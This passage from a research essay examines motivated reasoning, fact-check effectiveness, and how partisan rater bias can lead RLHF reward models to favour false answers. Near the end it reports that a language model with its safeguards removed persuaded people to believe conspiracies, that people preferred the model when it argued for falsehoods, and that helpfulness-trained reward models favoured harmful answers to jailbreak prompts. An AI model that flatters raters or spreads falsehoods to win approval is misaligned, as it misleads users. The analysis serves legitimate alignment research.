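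Random assignment does not separate motivation from prior belief. As Tappin and colleagues point out, when an experimenter reverses a result so that it contradicts a participant's politics, it usually also contradicts what that participant already believed about the issue. The experimenter therefore cannot tell which conflict affected the participant's response.

Trust in sources creates a similar ambiguity. Druckman and McGrath's *The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning In Climate Change Preference Formation* (2018) discusses an experiment in which a message about the scientific consensus on climate change moved most groups but not knowledgeable Republicans. Those Republicans may have dismissed the message because they disliked its conclusion, or they may have wanted the right answer but had little confidence in climate scientists. Both explanations predict the same data, which Druckman and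 McGrath call the observational equivalence problem. Their standard for accuracy-motivated reasoning is stricter than the one in the example of Ann and Bob, since they think an accuracy-minded person should evaluate evidence independently of the belief it concerns. But they too conclude that most of the climate research cannot separate motive from honest differences in trust, which makes motivated reasoning difficult to identify but not necessarily rare.

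Prior beliefs can affect answers even in the table experiments, where participants had to say what the numbers showed, not whether gun bans work. Participants who cannot follow the table may guess that it shows what they already think is true, while those who understand it may sensibly recheck a surprising result and accept an expected one.

Yu and Opfer found some evidence for the role of prior belief in an experiment with 1,000 Americans. Before showing the tables, they asked participants what effect they expected the gun ban or the skin cream to have. Numeracy did not interact with politics as Kahan and colleagues had reported, but it did interact with prior opinions. More numerate participants did better than less numerate ones only when the data supported their expectations. This was also true of the skin cream, on which no political party has a position but many participants turned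 out to have opinions. The analysis was exploratory, and participants answered correctly only about half the time, so the result should not carry too much weight. Stagnaro and colleagues looked for an interaction between numeracy and prior beliefs in their larger sample and did not find one.

Stagnaro and colleagues also tried to separate the effects of identity and prior belief statistically. Controlling for prior beliefs reduced the effect of political identity only from 9.3 to 8.1 points, while a match with prior beliefs added another 6 points. This suggests that identity has an effect separate from prior belief. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a short survey measures prior beliefs imperfectly, and whatever it misses may show up as an effect of identity. In their review of the field, *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025) still list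 how to tell whether a measured bias is motivated as an open problem.

### A message with nothing to learn from

*The Fake News Effect* (Thaler, 2020) avoids the problem by building each message around the participant's own belief. About 1,000 Americans answered factual questions with numerical answers, such as the murder rate at the end of Barack Obama's presidency. For each question, they gave the number they thought was equally likely to be too high or too low. They then read a message saying that the true answer was greater or less than their guess. The message came from one of two sources picked at random, "True News", which was always right, or "Fake News", which was always wrong. Participants estimated the probability that it came from True News.

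Suppose the message says "greater". True News would send it if the answer is above the guess, and Fake News if the answer is below. The participant has just said that these are equally likely, so the message is as likely to come from one source as from the other. In Thaler's model, a person's judgment is the sum of three terms:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{True}\mid m)}{P(\text{Fake}\mid m)} = \log\frac{P(\text{True})}{P(\text{Fake})} + \log\frac{P(m\mid \text{True})}{P(m\mid \text{Fake})} + \text{motive}$$

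Here *m* is the message, and the middle term, which is what a Bayesian learns from the message, is log(0.5/0.5), or zero. This holds for a Republican who guesses a high murder rate and for a Democrat who guesses a low one, because each reads a message about their own guess. If Republicans still find "greater" more trustworthy and Democrats find "less" more trustworthy, their prior beliefs about the murder rate cannot explain the difference.

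Participants rated messages favouring their party as 9 percentage points more likely to come from True News than messages against it. The difference was significant for eight of the nine political topics and larger among stronger partisans. On neutral questions, such as the latitude of the centre of the United States, trust fell in between, so people seem to have both overtrusted good news and undertrusted bad news. Thaler repeated the experiment a year later with a new sample and a preregistered plan, and the main findings held.

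Participants also trusted Fake News more than True News on political topics, by 6 points. Their guesses tended to be wrong in the direction that suited them, and messages from Fake News said the true answer was even further in that direction.

One weakness of the design is that it assumes people correctly report the median of their beliefs. If participants' first guesses were less partisan than their real beliefs, a message favouring their party would look more credible to them even without motivated reasoning. Thaler considered whether people's beliefs might become more partisan as they think longer about a question, but found no sign that they chose to spend more time on welcome messages than on unwelcome ones.

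Thaler's result is the best evidence here that motive has an effect of its own, but we can't use it to estimate how much of the bias in ordinary judgments comes from motive. The design removes prior beliefs, which would also affect real ratings, and a 9-point difference in trust is not on the same scale as the headline results.

### Paying for correct answers

A participant might also report more trust in a congenial message than they feel. Survey respondents usually lose nothing by answering falsely, so researchers have tried paying them for correct answers. If partisans know the truth and answer falsely only to support their side, a small payment should get them to give the correct answer.

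Paying people for correct answers shrinks the gap between the parties. In *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* (2015), Bullock, Gerber and colleagues asked Democrats and Republicans questions with partisan implications, such as how unemployment had changed under a president. Small payments for correct answers removed more than half of the gap between the two parties' answers. Also offering a smaller payment for admitting they did not know removed about 80% of it. In *You Cannot Be Serious* (2015), Prior, Sood and Khanna found that incentives for accuracy cut partisan bias in reports about the economy by about half.

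Payment had a smaller effect on judgements of news. Rathje, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy and social motivations shape judgements of (mis)information*, paid Americans for correctly judging true and false political headlines in experiments with 3,364 participants. Payment reduced partisan bias by about 30%, mainly because people became more willing to believe true headlines that favoured the other party. One likely reason for the smaller effect is that payment can only bring out what people know or can work out. Many partisans have a fair idea of whether unemployment rose, but few can know whether an unfamiliar headline is real.

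These percentages don't necessarily show the share of partisan answers that were insincere, because payment encourages effort as well as honesty. Someone who answers carelessly for free and thinks harder for a dollar was not lying the first time. In Kunda's terms, payment also strengthens the goal of being accurate relative to the goal of reaching a particular conclusion, so some of the bias it removes may be motivated reasoning. Rathje and colleagues found that appealing to accuracy without offering money also helped, which fits this interpretation at least as well as it fits cheering.

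Ignorance is another complication. Partisan gaps shrank further when Bullock and colleagues also paid for "don't know" answers, which suggests that many people had no real belief to report or hide and were guessing in their party's favor.

Paid answers may also be less sincere than unpaid ones. A participant who distrusts fact-checkers can still predict their verdict, and will report it if that earns money. Some people, however, would rather make their point than collect a small payment. Thaler cites an experiment in which participants gave up money to make political statements. The share of the gap that payment removes could therefore overstate or understate insincerity.

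Thaler also paid for accuracy, which makes cheering a less likely explanation of the 9-point difference, though perhaps not by much. Under the scoring rule, a participant who privately thought the odds were even and reported 60% lost an expected 1 point out of 100, so a slight exaggeration barely lowered the expected score. Thaler's better argument is that the half of participants who guessed again after reading the message were more likely to follow it if it favoured their party. Someone who was only cheering would already have given a partisan answer the first time and would have no reason to move further in that direction. This makes pure cheering unlikely, although it doesn't rule out participants who exaggerated a little more each time they answered.

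### What would change a rater's choice

Raters who earn the same whichever answer they pick lose no money by cheering for their side with insincere answers, just like participants in an unpaid survey. They may also have a motive that survey participants lack, since a rating can influence what a chatbot tells other people. A rater who knows that Clinton never went to jail may still want a chatbot to say that she did.

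Paying raters for correct choices should work fairly well against both, provided that the developers know the right answer to some of the questions and raters cannot tell which ones. The paid answers need not be sincere, since the reward model learns only from the choice.

A rater who is honestly mistaken needs evidence. Bob went from 20% to 43% after a single study he thought was probably worthless, and a source he trusted would have moved him further. Payment would do little for him unless it led him to look something up, because he is already giving the answer he thinks is right. Druckman and McGrath conclude that evidence for such people has to meet their standards of credibility, which may differ from those of the person supplying it.

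If a rater wants the claim to be true, payment and more evidence may both reduce the bias without removing it. Payment gives the rater a reason to be careful, but Thaler's participants had money at stake and still leaned towards their party. More evidence gives the rater more to judge, but the motive affects that judgment too. Druckman and McGrath argue that such people change their opinion only if what they want changes, or if they are given a way to accept the fact and still get what they want.

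## How people receive corrections

If a critic of Hillary Clinton believes she went to jail, a chatbot that says she never did is correcting that person. For some years, many researchers and journalists feared that correcting partisans only hardens their beliefs. If so, the raters who most needed an honest answer would find it hardest to accept. Later experiments have largely removed that fear, but a narrower problem remains. People can believe a correction without liking it or trusting whoever made it, and those reactions may also affect their ratings.

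### The rise and fall of the backfire effect

The fear came mainly from Nyhan and Reifler's *When Corrections Fail* (2010). In 2005 and 2006, they gave students at a Catholic university in the American Midwest mock news articles in which a politician made a misleading claim. Some students, chosen at random, also read a passage correcting it. All the students then said how much they agreed with the misperception.

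The first article quoted George W. Bush defending the Iraq war, and the correction described an official report that Iraq had no stockpiles of banned weapons before the invasion. Among conservatives, 32% of those who did not see the correction agreed that Iraq had possessed such weapons, compared with 64% of those who saw it. Among everyone else, agreement was 22% without the correction and 13% with it. A correction about taxes had a similar effect on conservatives, raising from 36% to 67% the share who thought Bush's tax cuts had increased government revenue.

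Nyhan and Reifler called this a backfire effect. They suggested that people who mentally argue hard against an unwelcome fact may end up with more reasons for their original view than they had before.

The evidence was thin, since the first experiment had 33 conservatives and the tax experiment had 60. When Nyhan and Reifler repeated the weapons experiment with a simpler article and question, the correction made conservatives less likely to believe the claim. Correcting the belief that Bush had banned stem cell research did not persuade liberals, but it did not backfire either.

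The wording of the first experiment may also have contributed. Participants judged a statement that Iraq had the weapons but Saddam Hussein "was able to hide or destroy" them just before American troops arrived. Someone could agree with the statement and still accept that nobody had found any weapons.

Later, larger studies seldom found the backfire effect. According to Poynter (2016), Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter reported in a draft paper that they had tested corrections on 36 topics with 8,100 people and found a backfire only on the Iraq weapons claim. The finished paper, *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (Wood and Porter, 2017), covered 52 issues and more than 10,100 people and reported no backfire.

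Tappin and Gadsby (2019), in *Biased Belief in the Bayesian Brain*, reviewed other attempts to produce a backfire under favourable conditions. One research team presented evidence about gun control about ten days after a mass shooting in Orlando, and another researcher added insults to the evidence. Neither found much sign of a backfire. There were exceptions, such as politically knowledgeable supporters of Sarah Palin, who became more convinced that Barack Obama's health reform would create "death panels" after reading a correction. Tappin and Gadsby also point out that several studies often cited as evidence of the backfire effect measured preferences or intentions. When researchers also measured beliefs, these had often moved towards the evidence.

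Nyhan himself now thinks that backfire effects are extremely rare. Nyhan (2021), in *Why “backfire effects” do not explain the durability of political misperceptions*, argues that false beliefs last because the effects of corrections fade, corrections seldom reach the people who need them, and politicians keep repeating the false claims. When Obama released his full birth certificate in April 2011, more Americans accepted that he was born in the United States, but by 2012 the share who accepted it had fallen back to its earlier level. Before the 2016 election, only 3% of people who read a fact-checked article on an untrustworthy website also read the fact-check.

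A chatbot partly avoids the problem of getting corrections to the people who need them, because it can respond when someone expresses a mistaken belief.

### How far belief moves, and for how long

Porter and Wood (2021), in *The global effectiveness of fact-checking*, tested 22 fact-checks in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and the United Kingdom. The fact-checks reduced belief in false claims by at least 0.59 points on a five-point scale, about 15% of the scale's range. The false claims had raised belief by less than 0.07 points.

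A larger study during the 2020 American election found a somewhat smaller effect. *Conceptual Replication of Four Key Findings about Factual Corrections and Misinformation* (Coppock, Gross and colleagues, 2023) reports eight experiments with 17,681 participants and 21 false claims then circulating. Some participants saw only the false claim, others saw the claim followed by a PolitiFact fact-check, and a control group saw neither. Participants rated their belief from 0 (certain the claim was false) to 100 (certain it was true). Seeing the claim raised belief by 4.3 points on average, adding the fact-check lowered it by 10.5, and no fact-check increased belief in the claim it corrected.

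These effects fade, though usually not completely. Coppock and colleagues found that about 66% of the initial effect remained after a week or more, and about 50% remained in the panels they contacted a third time, more than two weeks after the first survey. They report that 40% remained after two weeks in Porter and Wood's study. They also mention research on COVID-19 claims in the United States and Britain in which the effect did not last. Fading is a bigger problem for users than for ratings, because raters normally judge an answer soon after reading it, when a correction should be strongest.

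Reviews that combine many experiments give more modest results for politics. In *Fact-Checking*, Walter and colleagues (2020) combined data from 20,963 participants and found that political fact-checks had an average effect of 0.29 standard deviations. If beliefs follow a bell curve, the average person who read a fact-check was more accurate than about 61% of people who did not. The effect was weaker for statements made in election campaigns and for fact-checks that refuted only part of a claim. People's existing beliefs, ideology and knowledge also reduced it substantially.

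Researchers disagree about the average effect of correcting scientific misinformation. In 2023, Man-pui Sally Chan and Dolores Albarracín combined 75 studies and concluded that attempts to debunk it were on average unsuccessful, with an effect of 0.11 that was not statistically significant. Butler, DeGutis and colleagues objected in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation* (2025) that this figure mixes two different effects.

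Suppose belief in a claim stands at 20 out of 100, rises to 50 after people read misinformation, and falls to 35 after a correction. The correction lowered belief by 15 points but left it 15 points above where it started. Chan and Albarracín counted the drop as positive and the remaining increase as negative, and averaged both kinds of number across studies, so a correction that reverses half the increase scores zero.

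Chan and Albarracin (2025), in *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, defended the combined measure as a test of whether corrections overcome misinformation, and said they had never suggested that corrections had no effect. They put the effect of correction alone at 0.39. That figure is more relevant to chatbots, which usually respond to beliefs users already hold. It may be too high, because Chan and Albarracin found signs that researchers tend not to publish studies in which corrections failed. Their 2023 analysis also found that corrections worked less well on politically polarized issues, where a rater's politics would matter most.

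Coppock and colleagues found less resistance among partisans than this might suggest. Fact-checks of false claims that favoured Republicans moved Republicans about as much as Democrats, while fact-checks of claims that favoured Democrats moved Democrats more than Republicans. These results may differ from those in the reviews because the false claims were on average only 13 days old when they entered the experiments, and a new rumour is probably easier to correct than something a person has believed for years. Coppock and colleagues suggest that Republicans may have been harder to move on claims favouring their side because they had seen those claims more often or trusted PolitiFact less.

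### Believing a correction without liking it

A correction that changes a belief usually doesn't change wider attitudes. In the 2020 experiments, fact-checks changed people's feelings towards the politicians and groups involved by less than a quarter of a point out of 100. *Correcting COVID-19 vaccine misinformation in 10 countries* describes a similar experiment from the summer of 2021. Coppock and colleagues report that about 39% of the correction's effect on belief was still detectable two weeks later, but that there was no evidence it changed attitudes to vaccines. Tappin and Gadsby describe a study in which supporters of the French politician Marine Le Pen accepted facts about immigration that were unfavourable to her case, but did not change how they intended to vote.

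A rater might accept that Clinton was never jailed but dislike her as much as before, and resent an answer that seems to take her side.

People also rate evidence as stronger or more convincing when it confirms what they already think, a finding Tappin and Gadsby call "extremely robust". They distinguish this from how far people change their beliefs. Bob, the imaginary sceptic about gun bans, for example, doubted a study but still moved towards its conclusion. Nyhan describes a similar pattern in real experiments, where people often update their beliefs after a correction but then doubt the credibility of what they have learned, or interpret it in a way that protects their political views.

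Raters who choose the better of two answers are evaluating information, so their choices may resemble Bob's opinion of the study more than his revised belief about gun bans.

Fewer studies measure trust in the corrector as an outcome. *Corrections of Scientific Misinformation are Impacted by Source Traits* reports an experiment in which people believed a correction more, and trusted the person making it more, when that person had more expertise and integrity. This does not mean that people will trust the same corrector more after hearing something unwelcome.

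Corrections may also make people warier in general. In experiments with about 6,100 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong, *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* found that common measures against misinformation reduced belief in false claims but also made people more sceptical of true ones.

Better wording might make a correction more welcome, but the evidence is mixed. Martel, Mosleh and Rand (2021), in *You're Definitely Wrong, Maybe*, studied corrections of social media posts and found that the style of the correction made very little difference. But *Framing fact-checks as a "confirmation" increases engagement with corrections of misinformation* reports that social media users in four countries engaged more with fact-checks that confirmed a true statement than with ones that refuted a false one. A chatbot could likewise open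 with the true statement that nobody ever charged Clinton with a crime, instead of telling the user they are wrong, and be just as accurate. Engagement on social media differs from a rating, but it resembles one more than a measure of belief does.

### Conversations with an AI

Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand ran the best-known experiment with an AI corrector, published in 2024 as *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. They recruited 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Participants described the theory in their own words, gave the evidence they found convincing, and rated their belief from 0 to 100. They then exchanged three rounds of messages with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, which the researchers had instructed to argue against the theory by responding to that evidence. A control group discussed an unrelated subject with the model.

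Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was just as large two months later. About a quarter of the participants who had discussed their theory ended the conversation below the midpoint of the belief scale. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and judged one misleading and none false.

This is a larger and more lasting change than most fact-checks produce, although the experiments differ too much for a strict comparison. A fact-check gives every reader the same text, while the model could address the reasons each person gave, and could do so three times. Participants had also agreed to the conversation.

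Later work suggests that the evidence in the conversation matters more than the speaker's manner or identity. In *Just the Facts*, from 2025, Costello, Pennycook and Rand varied the model's instructions and found that the effect disappeared when the model could not use facts and evidence. Esther Boissin and colleagues, also in 2025, told some of their 955 participants that they were talking to a human expert and others that it was an AI. The conversations reduced false beliefs in both groups, with no significant difference between them.

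However, evidence can persuade people even when it is false. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, also from 2025, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 language models on 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 participants. Models persuaded people largely by supplying a lot of information, and the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

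A 2026 paper by Costello and colleagues, *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, comes closest to separating belief from ratings. In three experiments, 2,724 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with OpenAI's GPT-4o, which argued either for the theory or against it. A version of the model without its usual safeguards was about as effective at raising belief as at lowering it. Participants nevertheless rated the AI more positively, and their trust in AI increased more, when it argued for the theory.

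The two kinds of conversation were about equally persuasive, but participants preferred the one that supported the falsehood. They had not started out as firm believers, so a wish to defend an existing belief does not obviously explain the preference. They may have found a hidden plot more interesting than its refutation, or enjoyed having their suspicions taken seriously.

### Does accepting a correction lead to a good rating?

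Other things being equal, people should rate an answer more highly if they come to believe it is true. But corrections can make beliefs more accurate on average without leading most people who held the false belief to reject it.

If a rater is 80% sure that Clinton went to jail and reads both answers, the false answer would raise that confidence by about 4 points and the correct one would lower it by about 10, based on averages from the 2020 election experiments. The rater would then be roughly 74% sure, which is closer to the truth, but would still pick the false answer as more accurate. Only raters who began a little above 50% would change sides. Individual raters vary, and some may change their minds completely while others do not move at all. The fact-checks in those experiments also carried PolitiFact's name and verdict, whereas two chatbot answers usually appear with equal authority.

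Raters who change their minds after a correction may still rate the correct answer lower because they dislike it or expect the user to dislike it. On political subjects, accepting a correction is therefore probably a weak predictor of rating it highly. The 2026 conspiracy experiments support this, but their participants talked to only one version of the AI, while a rater usually compares two answers.

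None of the correction experiments described here directly measured the link between accepting a correction and preferring the answer that gives it. A suitable test would ask people who hold a mistaken political belief to choose between an answer that corrects them and one that agrees with them, and would measure the belief before and after. Some participants would probably accept the correction and still choose the answer that agrees with them. Counting them would show how often raters penalize an answer that had corrected their belief.

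## Estimating how often biased raters reward a falsehood

The headline experiments give rough values for how much truth and politics each affect people's judgments. These values can be combined with a simple model of choice to estimate how often a rater would pick a false answer over a true one. The estimate is only an illustration, because participants in those experiments judged single headlines, whereas a rater compares two answers.

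### One rater and two answers

Suppose a rater picks whichever answer seems more accurate, and that an answer's perceived accuracy is

$$d \cdot [\text{true}] \;+\; b \cdot [\text{congenial}] \;+\; \text{noise}$$

Each bracket equals 1 if the description fits the answer and 0 otherwise. *d* is truth sensitivity, and *b* is the extra credibility an answer gains by suiting the rater's politics. The noise covers everything else, such as the answer's wording and the rater's mood, and follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.

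For a rater who dislikes Hillary Clinton, the answer that accepts her imprisonment is false but congenial, so its perceived accuracy averages *b*. The correct answer averages *d*. The difference between two independent noise terms has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.414, so the rater picks the false answer with probability

$$P(\text{false answer wins}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{b-d}{1.414}\right)$$

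where Φ turns a position on the bell curve back into a percentage, reversing the *z* of signal detection theory.

A reasonable starting value for *d* is 1.12 standard deviations, the gap Pfänder and Altay found between ratings of true and false news. A reasonable starting value for *b* is 0.39, the amount by which participants in the same review marked down uncongenial headlines.

| | Calculation | False answer wins |
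|---|---|---|
| The falsehood suits the rater | (0.39 − 1.12) / 1.414 = −0.52 | 30% |
| Neither answer suits the rater better | (0 − 1.12) / 1.414 = −0.79 | 21% |
| The truth suits the rater | (0 − 1.12 − 0.39) / 1.414 = −1.07 | 14% |

On these figures, Clinton's critics choose the false answer about twice as often as her supporters, but most critics still choose the correct one. Most of their errors would occur without partisan bias, which adds 9 points to an error rate of 21%.

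Under the Bradley-Terry model, if raters prefer the falsehood 21% of the time, the correct answer's reward is about 1.30 points higher. If they prefer it 30% of the time, the lead is 0.83 points. A pool of only Clinton's critics would therefore shrink the lead by about a third, but the correct answer would still earn the higher reward.

### When the falsehood wins a majority

Raters whom the falsehood suits choose it more than half the time only if *b* is greater than *d*. This holds whatever the exact shape of the noise, as long as errors in either direction are equally likely. People accept congenial false headlines more often than uncongenial true ones under the same condition.

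With *b* at 0.39, a claim has to be quite hard to judge before this happens. If *d* is only 0.3, the falsehood wins Φ(0.09/1.414), or 53%, of choices by raters it suits and Φ(−0.69/1.414), or 31%, of choices by the others. For it to win a majority overall, the share *s* of raters who find it congenial must satisfy

$$0.525\,s + 0.313\,(1-s) > 0.5$$

which requires *s* to be above about 88%.

Some experiments suggest a much larger *b*. *Partisan belief in new misinformation is resistant to accuracy incentives* (Stein, Keuschnigg and van de Rijt, 2024) studied online crowd workers, who probably resemble paid raters more than a cross-section of voters would. The researchers wrote 20 tweet-length summaries of politically charged findings from academic journals and altered half of them to contradict the research. Participants were unlikely to have heard of the findings, so they had to judge the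 summaries by plausibility.

In the first experiment, workers on a flat fee accepted 68% of congenial truths, 52% of congenial falsehoods, 40% of uncongenial truths and 26% of uncongenial falsehoods. Converting these percentages with *z* gives a *d* of about 0.40 and a *b* of about 0.71. Other workers gained 10 cents for each message they classified correctly and lost 10 cents for each one they got wrong. Their *d* was higher, at 0.60, and their *b* lower, at 0.48, so truth affected their judgments more than politics did. The second experiment used a different platform and stakes of $1.50 per message. Payment also helped there, but *b* remained larger than *d*.

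The table applies the formula to these results and to two of the headline experiments. The last column shows the share of raters who must find the falsehood congenial before the pool chooses it more than half the time.

| | *d* | *b* | Wins among raters it suits | Wins among raters the truth suits | Share of pool needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 1.12 | 0.39 | 30% | 14% | Never wins |
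| Hard claim | 0.30 | 0.39 | 53% | 31% | 88% |
| Gawronski and colleagues, fourth experiment | 0.56 | 0.80 | 57% | 17% | 83% |
| Schwalbe and colleagues, larger sample | 0.34 | 0.70 | 60% | 23% | 73% |
| Stein and colleagues, first experiment, flat fee | 0.40 | 0.71 | 59% | 22% | 77% |
| The same, paid for accuracy | 0.60 | 0.48 | 47% | 22% | Never wins |
| Stein and colleagues, second experiment, flat fee | 0.35 | 0.82 | 63% | 20% | 70% |
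| The same, paid for accuracy | 0.48 | 0.64 | 54% | 21% | 86% |

Even when politics influences raters more than truth does, the pool will favour a falsehood only if at least 70% of raters are on the side it suits. A pool that is 55% Republican would fall short of that, but a workforce drawn mostly from one country might reach it on questions about that country's conflicts with its neighbours.

### How much the assumptions matter

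The starting value of *d* is probably a little high for politics, since it also covers news about health and other subjects. Pfänder and Altay found that people were somewhat worse at telling true from false in political headlines than in those about COVID-19. They also found below-average discernment in the three papers that used headlines collected automatically as outlets published them. New claims that nobody has yet debunked may therefore be harder to judge than average.

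A moderately larger *b* does not change the result much. *Understanding belief in political statements using a model-driven experimental approach*, a registered report on claims by politicians, found that political fit had an effect of about 0.66 on belief and only about 0.08 on the ability to tell true from false. If *b* is 0.66 and *d* stays at 1.12, raters whom the falsehood suits choose it 37% of the time, compared with 30% before.

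Time pressure has a similar effect. In *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias* (Sultan, Tump and colleagues, 2022), 760 Americans judged 32 headlines, and about half of them had only six seconds for each. Truth sensitivity was 1.17 in the hurried group and 1.44 in the other, and political fit still influenced the hurried group's judgments. The same proportional drop would lower *d* from 1.12 to 0.91 and raise the falsehood's share to 36%.

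Raters may also look a claim up. Participants in headline experiments mostly seem to have relied on what they already knew, so the 30% best describes raters who don't fact-check. If half the raters checked and then always chose the truth, the falsehood's share would fall to 15%, and on the hard claim from 53% to 26%. But searching can mislead people. Pfänder and Altay's review includes a 2024 paper by Aslett and colleagues whose title states that online searches to evaluate misinformation "can increase its perceived veracity". Raters may also be more inclined to check an unwelcome answer than a welcome one. If only Clinton's supporters checked, her critics would make as many errors as before, and the gap between the two groups' error rates would widen.

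It is also unclear whether the effect of 1.12 standard deviations refers to the spread of single ratings, which the formula needs, or the spread of people's average ratings, which is smaller because averaging removes some of the noise. Pfänder and Altay counted every rating as a separate observation, which suggests the figure refers to single ratings. However, they took the summary figures for 21 of their 67 papers from the publications, and some of those figures may describe averages.

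If all the figures described averages, the estimates would move towards 50%. Suppose each average covers ten headlines and a fifth of the variance in ratings comes from lasting differences between people. The averages then have 0.2 + 0.8/10 = 0.28 times the variance of single ratings, and 0.53 times the standard deviation. If we multiply both *d* and *b* by 0.53, raters would choose the falsehood 39% of the time when it is the more congenial answer, 34% when neither answer is, and 29% when the truth is. Both values shrink by the same factor, so whichever is larger stays larger.

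The problem is probably less serious than this, because an analysis of single answers gives a similar value for *d*. In the experiments combined in Sultan and colleagues' 2024 review, participants correctly classified 68.5% of true headlines and 67.2% of false ones. Converted with *z*, these percentages give a *d* of 0.93. The review's own estimate of 1.19 is higher because its statistical model separates out differences between people and between headlines. Adjusting for differences between people suits paired choices, since a rater who distrusts everything distrusts both answers equally. With *d* at 0.93 and *b* unchanged, raters whom the falsehood suits would choose it 35% of the time.

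Averages can also hide the questions where bias does most harm. Some of the variation counted as noise in the formula comes from differences between claims, since some falsehoods sound right to almost everyone. Suppose these differences account for a quarter of the variance in the gap between the two answers. Under the starting values, a majority of the raters whom the falsehood suits would then choose it on 15% of questions, compared with 6% if they had no bias. The one-quarter is a guess, but with any such variation, an overall figure of 30% could include some questions on which partisan raters consistently reward the wrong answer.

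The estimate depends most on the assumption that raters choose the answer that seems more accurate. When Gawronski and colleagues asked people which headlines they would share, *d* was about 0.03 and *b* was 0.88. If raters chose answers this way, the falsehood would win 73% of choices by those it suited, and it would win a majority overall if it suited only slightly more than half the pool. Few raters can be that indifferent to truth, but instructions that put helpfulness first may make them somewhat more indifferent.

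### What happens when developers pool the ratings

In an evenly split pool, opposite biases nearly cancel. With the starting values, raters on one side choose the falsehood 30% of the time and those on the other side 14%. The average is 22%, compared with 21% for unbiased raters. The pool as a whole chooses the truth more often than the falsehood for any positive *d*, however large *b* becomes.

The true answer's lead can become very small, though. Suppose *d* is 0.3 and political fit is worth 2 standard deviations. The falsehood then wins 89% of choices among raters on one political side and 5% on the other, or 47% overall, compared with 42% without bias. The ratings mostly reflect which party each rater supports, so the reward model learns little about which answer is true.

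Liberals and conservatives may not be equally biased either. Clemm von Hohenberg (2023), in *Truth and Bias, Left and Right*, asked 1,393 Americans about news items sampled at random from a large collection rather than picked by hand. Conservatives were worse than liberals at telling true items from false ones, but their judgments depended less on whether an item fit their politics.

To see what such a difference would do, suppose that conservatives have a *d* of 0.9 and a *b* of 0.3, and liberals a *d* of 1.3 and a *b* of 0.5. In an evenly split pool, raters choose a falsehood that suits conservatives 22% of the time and one that suits liberals 24% of the time. Under these invented values, the liberal falsehood does slightly better even though liberals are the better judges of truth, but the gap is too small to matter much.

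Balancing the number of raters from each party does not help with myths that both parties like. If a flattering story about national history appeals equally to Democrats and Republicans, every rater adds *b* to the same answer, and the falsehood still wins 30% of the choices, or 53% on the hard claim. A common misconception can also win without flattering anyone. If a falsehood sounds 0.3 standard deviations more plausible than the truth, *d* is −0.3 for that question, and unbiased raters choose the falsehood 58% of the time.

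Some developers ask several people to rate each pair and keep only the majority's choice, which reduces random mistakes but amplifies a bias shared by most of the pool. If each rater independently has a 30% chance of choosing the falsehood, it wins a vote among three raters 22% of the time and a vote among five 16% of the time. If each has a 60% chance, it wins 65% and 68% of the time. In the second case, the score gap that best fits the choices grows from 0.41 points in favour of the falsehood with single ratings to 0.77 with votes of five.

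### Hidden context and the Borda count

A reward model is normally trained without information about who made each choice. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such missing information "hidden context", which covers anything that influences the ratings but is not given to the reward model, such as a rater's politics, momentary confusion or personal interpretation of the instructions.

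Some hidden context is harmless. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the reward model ranks answers by their average value to raters if the hidden context adds independent noise from the same distribution to every answer, and that distribution has a fairly ordinary shape. The bell-curve noise in the estimate above meets these conditions, but partisan bias does not, because it helps only some answers, and a rater who favours one side's answer usually disfavours the other's.

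When the condition fails, the reward model ranks answers by a voting rule called the Borda count. For a prompt with *N* possible answers, the count of answer *y* is

$$B(y) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{y'} P(y \succ y')$$

or the average probability that a rater prefers *y* to another answer. With only two answers, this is the same as a majority vote. With three or more, an answer can lose to another in a direct comparison and still receive a higher score.

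Suppose the language model can respond to the Clinton question with a correct answer, a false one, or an evasive one that calls the matter controversial. In a pool of raters, 60% rank them in the order correct, false, evasive. The other 40% rank them false, correct, evasive. The correct answer beats the false one 60% of the time and the evasive one every time, for an average of 80%. The false answer averages 70%, from 40% against the correct answer and 100% against the evasive one. (Comparing each answer with itself, as the formula does, would not change the order.)

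Now suppose the 40% choose the evasive answer whenever they see it beside the correct one. The correct answer's average falls to 60%. The false answer keeps its 70% and receives the highest score, even though 60% of raters still prefer the correct answer to either alternative.

Those raters might be voting tactically. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that the Borda count can reward people for misreporting their preferences, a weakness voting theorists have long known about. But the raters could also be sincere, since a committed partisan may really prefer an evasion to an unwelcome correction.

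The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn evenly from all possible answers, and a reward model that can give each answer any score. Real training meets none of these conditions exactly, but the example still shows that the result can depend on which other answers the raters see. The correct answer would have won if the language model had never produced the evasive one.

Comparisons also leave out how much a choice matters to the person making it. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions and learns from customers, most of whom have high incomes. The majority would slightly rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less, which greatly harms the few who need it. A false claim about voting rules could do similar damage if most raters found it mildly pleasing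 and a minority relied on it. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from such comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested the effect of hidden context on real ratings, though not political ones. They used an Anthropic dataset in which raters chose the more helpful answer in some comparisons and the less harmful one in others. They trained reward models on each part and on both together, then checked how the models scored answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful responses. The model trained on helpfulness scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 52% of the prompts, compared with 4% for the model trained on harmlessness and 25% for the combined model. Ratings of political answers could be mixed in a similar way if some raters thought their task was to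 check facts and others thought it was to please the user.

### How many prompts concern partisan facts

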